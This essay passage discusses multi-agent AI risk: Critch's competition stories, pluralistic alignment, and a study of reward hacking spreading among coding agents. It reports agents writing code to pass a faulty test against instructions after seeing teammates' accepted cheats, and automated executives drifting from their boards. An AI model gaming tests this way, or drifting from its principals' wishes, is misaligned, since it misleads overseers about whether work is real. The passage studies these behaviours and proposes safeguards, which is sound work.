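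Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending doesn't change. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going, and changing the whole group's plan may be easier than diverting one member. Making a single company's AI safer might likewise leave the outcome unchanged, because competition would favour another company that produced more. Critch therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure as well as improve each system.

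Other alignment researchers objected that the systems in this story are ordinary cases of misalignment. A company's AI that was loyal to its shareholders would have no reason to value production for its own sake. It would warn the board, and if oxygen were running out, it would work to secure the supply. One critic also thought that looking after people would cost a business so little that rivals who neglected them would gain hardly any advantage.

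Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. A board might tell its automated chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down. The AI obeys, and its decisions drift from what the board would have chosen. Every board wishes the others would bring back the meetings, but none will do so alone because its company would fall behind.

The objection is fair, because the story leaves out the decision at which a loyal system would let its owners die. But the answer is plausible, though limited. In the 2013 race model, two teams also choose a level of risk that both would rather avoid. The disagreement is mostly about how large an advantage a company gains by neglecting people, which nobody has measured.

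The Production Web is also a better argument against unchecked competition than against variety. Its businesses all use variants of one algorithm, and the story would be just as plausible if they used identical copies. Replacing many models with one would leave the rival owners and their incentives in place.

An extra model makes people safer when it can stop a mistake, but less safe when it gives another rival the power to start a disaster. In another of Critch's stories, two hostile countries each build a system that detects attacks and triggers total retaliation. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. The second country's system adds to the danger because either system can start the war. But if one country used a second, independently built detector to check its first, it would retaliate against a false alarm only if both detectors raised one.

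### One model that represents many views

Developers might hope to get the benefits of variety from a single model. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three ways for one model to reflect people's differing values. Suppose 60% of a country's people want less immigration and 40% don't:

- **Overton pluralism** means that the model presents every reasonable view in its answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
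- **Steerable pluralism** means that the model faithfully answers from whichever perspective the user specifies.
- **Distributional pluralism** means that the model's answers match the population's. Asked 100 times, it would favour less immigration about 60 times.

If a model presents a range of reasonable views, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and a generous definition can make weak claims look as credible as strong ones. Steering a model towards the views of a broad group can produce a stereotype of that group. Matching a model's answers to the views of a population requires choosing the population, which is hard for a chatbot with users all over the world.

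Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that ordinary post-training reduces distributional pluralism. They measured the gap between models' answers to opinion questions and those of people in several countries, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. For American respondents, the gap was 0.36 for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B and 0.52 for the post-trained version. The gap also grew in nearly all the other pairs they tested. The models are old, but the result fits the concern that post-training pushes models towards a few favoured answers.

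Researchers have since tried to train models to be pluralistic. Some earlier work combined a base model with several models that each represented a community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present the different views.

These forms of pluralism don't settle disputes between agents that have to act. Two agents could list the same reasonable views on which programming language to use and still have orders to install different ones. Steerable models would each answer from their own principal's perspective and could still disagree. With distributional pluralism, two copies that each choose one option 60% of the time and the other 40% would disagree in 48% of cases by chance alone.

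Somebody still has to choose a rule for turning many views into one decision. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of such rules for scoring a model against a "jury" of people. Suppose three users rate one plan 9, 9 and 1, and another plan 6, 6 and 5. A rule that maximises the average picks the first plan, while one that protects the worst-off person picks the second. Two developers who chose different rules could therefore build agents that conflict over which plan to follow, even if both represented all three users perfectly.

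It may also be hard to tell whose values a model is applying. For one kind of decision, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that models were about equally accurate even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's decision process. A company that checks only the final answers could therefore miss the difference.

### How contact between agents can erode variety

Different models may become more alike once they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads between agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish.

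When working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three OpenAI models. These are the percentages of agents that cheated:

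| Model | No cheats in view | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's starting rate is well above 7%, probably because agents in teams also learned that the check accepts any code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 44% of single agents cheated after reading the same statement about the check.

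The gap between Luna and GPT-4.1 shrank from 35 percentage points to 6. On this evidence, a company that used both models to get a second opinion could lose most of the difference between them if it let them read each other's work. But contact doesn't make every pair of models more alike, since the gap between GPT-4.1 and Terra grew from 8 points to 26. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Claude models don't always resist copying, however. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

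All the live agents in a team ran the same model, so the claim that mixed teams lose variety is an inference. Vaid's larger networks offer a hint about how a mixed team might behave. Each network had 256 positions, and every agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code, much as a more resistant model might. Cheating among the other agents reached 30% within a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

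A resistant model may therefore do little good if it only sets an example. Its example could even encourage cheating, because other agents would see its honest code fail the faulty test. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

Warnings also have to come before the check accepts a cheat. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the check had already accepted. Rejecting cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a rejected cheat in the record still cheated, perhaps because it showed them how to pass.

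Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. In the large networks, though, every agent followed the rule on the new problem.

Contact between agents can suppress useful differences as well as spread bad habits. In another of Anthropic's tests, four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. The agents often failed to share what they knew or gave in to the apparent consensus.

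The user in Collina and colleagues' theorem avoids much of this danger by talking to each system privately. A company that wants an independent second opinion could likewise collect each model's answer before any of them sees another's. For programming teams, Vaid recommends that the system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.
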